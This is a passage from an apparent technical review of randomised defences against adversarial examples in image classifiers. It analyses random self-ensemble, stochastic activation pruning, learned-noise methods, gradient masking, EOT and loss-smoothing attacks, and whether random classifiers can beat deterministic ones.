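The third row is more interesting than Liu and colleagues suggest, because it roughly shows the effect of training noise alone. Its network was trained on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 but classified without noise. Its gain over the undefended network was three quarters of random self-ensemble's at c = 0.01, about half at c = 0.03 and about a third at c = 0.2. These fractions are at best suggestive, because the network's training noise was only a quarter as strong as the image noise in random self-ensemble and its activation function was different.

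The perturbation size that a fixed c allows also depends on the scale of the network's scores. Suppose the margin is M and falls by s per unit of distance. The attacker then minimises c · (M − s·r) + r² over the distance r, which gives r = c·s/2, and the attack succeeds if c is at least 2M/s². With M = 8 and s = 40, the boundary is 0.2 away and the attack succeeds from c = 0.01. Dividing all the scores by 10 leaves the boundary 0.2 away but raises the required c to 0.1. A network with smaller scores therefore looks more robust at a given c than it is.

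Liu and colleagues also report results by distance, which avoid this problem. With an average Euclidean perturbation of 0.21, the attack succeeded on more than 99 per cent of images against the undefended network and about 20 per cent against random self-ensemble. Random self-ensemble therefore did improve resistance to this attack, but the perturbation was small, about an eighth of the largest Euclidean distance that the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits. The attack's objective accounted for the randomness, but a fair comparison with a deterministic network also requires the averaging to have converged.

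Random self-ensemble was slightly less accurate than adversarial training with multi-step PGD, which took about ten times as long. A later compilation by Yang and colleagues lists random self-ensemble, with a different architecture, at 40.0 per cent accuracy under PGD, below most of the adversarially trained networks in the same list.

Yu and colleagues found that random self-ensemble resisted Carlini–Wagner attacks on MNIST but did very poorly against the fast gradient sign method. They attribute this to noise levels hand-tuned for one attack, and report that retuning them for the other failed. The two attacks also allow very different perturbations. Changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.5 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 14, and there is no reason to expect noise that protects against short perturbations to protect against one that long.

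### Prediction noise added to a finished network

Stochastic activation pruning is a better example of prediction noise alone, because it adds randomness to a network that is already trained, and the network still classifies well. It keeps each activation with a probability that grows with the activation's size, and divides the ones it keeps by that probability so that the average stays the same.

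The very low accuracy that Athalye and colleagues published for this defence came from a faulty reimplementation. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that the reimplementation classified from a single run instead of averaging over many. To keep clean accuracy at about 83 per cent, it had to sample twice as many activations in each layer as the designers prescribed, which made the network less random.

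The difference matters most for small activations. In a wide layer with the prescribed amount of sampling, an activation a tenth of the average size is kept about 9.5 per cent of the time, and the network multiplies it by about 10.5 when it is kept. Doubling the sampling raises the chance to 18 per cent and lowers the factor to 5.5. Gradients are therefore much noisier with the prescribed amount of sampling than with twice as much.

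When Dhillon and Carlini set the sampling to the prescribed level and averaged each prediction over 100 runs, the original attack no longer worked reliably. Even after more than 10,000 steps, it got fewer than half of the images classified as a chosen wrong class at a budget of 0.031. Adversarial images computed on the same network without pruning succeeded 70 per cent of the time. An attack that ignored the defence did better than one that used the defended network's gradients, a clear sign of gradient masking.

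They then combined the two in a repaired attack, which runs the pruned network forwards but computes the gradient as if nothing had been pruned. This reduced accuracy to 0.1 per cent, so prediction noise had given the trained network practically no robustness at this budget, even with averaging over 100 runs.

The episode also shows that an EOT attack can be weak. The original attack averaged ten gradients per step and still failed against a network with almost no robustness. Comparisons of noisy and noise-free networks should also include attacks that use gradients from the same weights with the noise turned off, which require no sampling.

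### Gradient masking in other published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on uninformative gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The paper's erratum changes how the attack on stochastic activation pruning worked, but not the conclusion about that defence.

Two of the others also used random changes at prediction time. The random resizing defence had appeared robust because its designers tested it only with attacks on a small, fixed set of resizings. They called an attack over many more resizings "computationally impossible". EOT broke the defence even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

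The other defence, by Guo and co-workers, altered images in several ways. One version dropped random pixels and filled them in again, and another rebuilt the image from patches of clean images. These operations are random and have no useful derivative, so Athalye and colleagues averaged over the randomness and computed gradients as if the operation left the image unchanged. This attack reduced the strongest version's accuracy to zero at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and co-workers had considered.

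Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

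Designers of noisy networks have since used the list as a test to pass. Yang and colleagues check their network with noisy features against all five signs and conclude that its 79.6 per cent accuracy under PGD is genuine. They compare PGD with black-box attacks that change one or two pixels, which are weaker than PGD. But they also report results for the Square attack, a stronger black-box method. At a budget of 32/255, it reduced accuracy to 18.6 per cent, while 100 steps of PGD reduced it to 26.4 per cent. The network therefore does show one of the signs, because a black-box attack was stronger than PGD.

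A network can also pass every item on the list against a weak attack, because an attack can improve steadily with more steps and a larger budget yet still be far from the best one. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) makes this criticism in its title and uses parametric noise injection as a test case.

### Why learned noise tends to disappear

Parametric noise injection, Learn2Perturb, simple and effective stochastic networks, and weight-covariance alignment all learn their noise levels during training. Parametric noise injection adds noise to each weight with a standard deviation α times that of the weights in its layer, and training adjusts α. Learn2Perturb, by Jeddi and others, learns separate noise strengths for individual parameters. The simple and effective networks of Yu and colleagues predict each unit's noise level from the output of the previous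 layer. Weight-covariance alignment also learns the correlations between the noise in different units.

Without a constraint, training usually reduces such noise. To second order, noise of standard deviation σ on one unit adds (σ²/2) · h to the loss, where h is the curvature of the loss with respect to that unit's activation. If h is positive, reducing σ always lowers the loss, so the best value of σ is zero.

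Yu and colleagues prevent this with a term that grows as the noise shrinks. In simplified form, training minimises

(σ²/2) · h − ω · log σ

where ω is the strength of the term. The minimum is at σ² = ω/h. With ω = 0.01 and h = 1, the noise settles at σ = 0.1. If h is 0.01, it settles at σ = 1. The network therefore puts most of its noise where the loss is least sensitive to it.

This keeps the noise up, but it doesn't force the network to become less sensitive to its input. As with fixed hidden noise, the network can multiply a layer's activations by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing its scores. The curvature h then falls by a factor of 100 and σ rises tenfold, so the noise stays the same size relative to the activations. The training loss, however, falls by ω · log 10, or 0.023. Unless something such as weight decay prevents it, training can keep lowering the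 loss this way without making the network more robust.

(Yu and colleagues cap the term, which stops rewarding noise once log σ exceeds a set value. In their attack tests on MNIST that value was 16, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about nine million, so the cap can hardly have mattered.)

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) write in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* that all four methods include a regulariser that stops the noise from shrinking to zero. In parametric noise injection, the regulariser seems to be adversarial training itself, since the learned noise nearly vanished when Rakin and colleagues trained on clean images only. A comparison of training with and without noise should therefore report the final noise levels, because the network trained "with noise" may end up with almost none.

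### Smoothing the loss before attacking

Eustratiadis and colleagues accept the usual explanation that random weights reduce overfitting and have an effect similar to Lipschitz regularisation. But they argue that part of noisy networks' apparent robustness also comes from a rough loss surface, where the gradient at one point poorly predicts the slope nearby.

Their attack deals with this by averaging gradients over nearby images as well as over the network's noise. At each PGD step it adds Gaussian noise to the current image to get 16 nearby images, draws the network's noise 16 times for each, and follows the average of all 256 gradients. EOT alone averages the gradient at a single point, so it can't smooth out bumps that remain even when the network's noise is averaged out exactly.

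They retrained all four learned-noise networks on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer architecture and attacked them at a budget of 8/255. The first column gives the published accuracy under ten-step PGD, as Yang and colleagues compiled it, and the other columns give the re-test results. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Published | PGD, 10 steps | Smoothed, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed, 100 steps |
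|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | 49.4 | 49.4 | 34.8 | 31.4 | 13.7 |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1 | 56.1 | 47.2 | 20.5 | 18.2 |
| Simple and effective networks | – | 39.8 | 21.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| Weight-covariance alignment | 71.4 | 61.7 | 53.3 | 58.6 | 37.6 |

The most basic problem with the published figures is that ten steps were too few. With 100 steps and no smoothing, accuracy fell by 35.6 points for Learn2Perturb and by 25.9 for the simple and effective networks. Smoothing then made little further difference to either. It mattered much more for weight-covariance alignment, which lost another 21 points. (Eustratiadis and colleagues had designed that method themselves, so they had no obvious interest in breaking it.)

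Yang and colleagues had tried a different check, averaging the gradient over 80 draws of the noise. Accuracy under this attack was 48.7 per cent for parametric noise injection, 53.3 for Learn2Perturb and 51.2 for Adv-BNN. These figures are almost the same as the published ones, so someone who saw only this test would conclude that the networks were robust. Increasing the number of attack steps lowered Learn2Perturb's accuracy far more than increasing the number of draws did.

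Eustratiadis and colleagues also tested each kind of averaging alone in ten-step attacks. Against parametric noise injection, accuracy was 50.6 per cent with neither, 49.1 with 16 noise draws, 48.7 with 16 nearby images and 34.8 with both. They take this as evidence that the two methods serve different purposes. But the combined attack uses 256 gradients per step, while each method alone uses only 16. Neither method alone matched the combined attack with 32 gradients per step, but that is still far fewer than 256.

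There is better evidence that smoothing does more than average out noise. It also weakened two defences that use no randomness, cutting the accuracy of one from 58.0 to 33.1 per cent and of the other from 63.2 to 43.9 per cent, so their loss surfaces must be rough even without noise. It is harder to tell whether the noisy networks' underlying loss surfaces are rough, because a surface plotted with fresh noise draws at every point looks rough even if the exact average is smooth.

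### When noise weakens adversarial training

Under the strongest attack, parametric noise injection kept only 13.7 per cent accuracy, although its training included adversarial images. Adversarial training without noise did much better in other work. Mądry and colleagues reported 46 per cent on CIFAR-10, and Rice and colleagues reported 53.1 per cent for an 18-layer network with early stopping. Their attacks were different, but the gap is large enough that the noise may have made adversarial training worse.

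This could plausibly happen because adversarial training depends on strong attacks. If noise misdirects the attacks that produce the training images, the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

Athalye and colleagues saw something similar in a defence without noise. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, which makes the gradient hard to use. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.031. A better attack reduced this to 30 per cent, well below the accuracy of ordinary adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the comparatively weak attack used in training.

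The re-test can't confirm this explanation for noise because it didn't include an adversarially trained network without noise under the same attack. The results also depend heavily on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, parametric noise injection kept 9.4 per cent accuracy under the strongest attack with an 18-layer network, but 31.3 per cent with a wider 34-layer one.

Eustratiadis and colleagues don't report what happens when the prediction noise is off. Testing this for parametric noise injection would only require setting α to zero, with no retraining. If accuracy under attack stayed at 13.7 per cent, any remaining robustness would be in the weights. If it fell, the noise would still be providing some protection at prediction time that this attack couldn't remove.

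### Re-evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests have mostly covered defences that add noise or random changes at prediction time, and these defences have done badly. *DRIFT* (2025) used EOT and approximate gradients to attack BaRT, which applies random transformations to the image. At a budget of 4/255, half the usual one, BaRT's accuracy was below 10 per cent on two of the networks tested. *DRIFT* also proposes a rival defence and reports more than 50 per cent accuracy for it on the same two networks, so an independent test would be more convincing.

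An attacker who sees only the network's outputs can also average out the noise. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) ran the Square attack on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, averaging up to ten outputs at each step. The attack succeeded almost 80 per cent of the time against one earlier randomised defence and 70 per cent against two others.

The paper's own defence multiplies the class scores by a random factor, which lowered the attacker's success rate by at least about 45 per cent. But rescaling the scores doesn't change the predicted class, so the defended network has exactly the same adversarial examples as the undefended one. The prediction noise only makes them harder to find, and the paper notes that a wider range of factors forces the attacker to use more queries. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence does not increase robustness if it just slows attacks down.

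*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) studies defences that clean an image with a random generative model before classifying it, and is more sceptical of EOT. It describes EOT as a transfer attack, because the attacker and the defender use different random draws, and therefore considers it insufficient. Perturbations computed on different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08.

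Such a low correlation doesn't mean that averaging must fail. In the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions, where the total variance of the gradient was ten times its squared mean length, two single-draw gradients have a cosine of 1/11, or about 0.09. Yet an attacker who averages over 100 draws reaches a cosine of 0.95 with the mean gradient. What matters is whether the draws share a common direction, and a small positive correlation suggests that they do. (The paper compared finished perturbations and not gradients, so the calculation is only a guide.)

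### Can a random classifier beat every deterministic one?

These experiments all compare particular networks. Pinot and others (2020) and Gnecco-Heredia and others (2023) studied the more general question of whether randomness can make a classifier more robust than any deterministic one.

Randomness at prediction time can help when the defender has only a few classifiers to choose from. Suppose two classifiers both recognise an image, but one fails when the attacker adds δ₁ and the other when the attacker adds δ₂, and no permitted perturbation fools both. An attacker who knows which classifier is in use always wins. If the defender instead tosses a coin to choose between them after the attack, the attacker wins only half the time, so the random mixture is more robust on this image than either classifier alone.

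But with two classes, the defender can always combine the same classifiers into a deterministic one that is at least as robust on average as the mixture. Let h(x) be the probability that a classifier drawn at random from the mixture assigns x to class 1. For an image of class 1, the attacker chooses the permitted perturbation that minimises h, and the mixture errs with probability 1 − min h. For an image of class 0, the attacker maximises h, and the mixture errs with probability max h.

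A deterministic classifier can choose class 1 whenever h(x) is above a threshold t. Under attack, it misclassifies an image of class 1 if min h ≤ t and an image of class 0 if max h > t. If t is chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, these errors have probabilities 1 − min h and max h. The error under attack, averaged over all thresholds, therefore equals that of the random classifier, so at least one threshold gives a deterministic classifier that does at least as well.

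The right threshold need not be ½, which is the one that the averaged prediction uses. Suppose attacks can lower h to 0.4 on every image of class 1 and raise it to 0.1 on every image of class 0. The random classifier then errs 60 per cent of the time on class 1 and 10 per cent on class 0. With a threshold of 0.3 there are no errors at all, but with a threshold of ½ the attacker succeeds on every image of class 1. (With more than two classes, a single threshold no longer determines the class, so this proof doesn't carry over directly.)

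For two classes, then, the final random choice is never necessary for robustness. But the deterministic classifier still needs h, which is an average over the prediction noise. Running the same weights once without noise computes a different function, whose robustness can only be determined by testing it experimentally.
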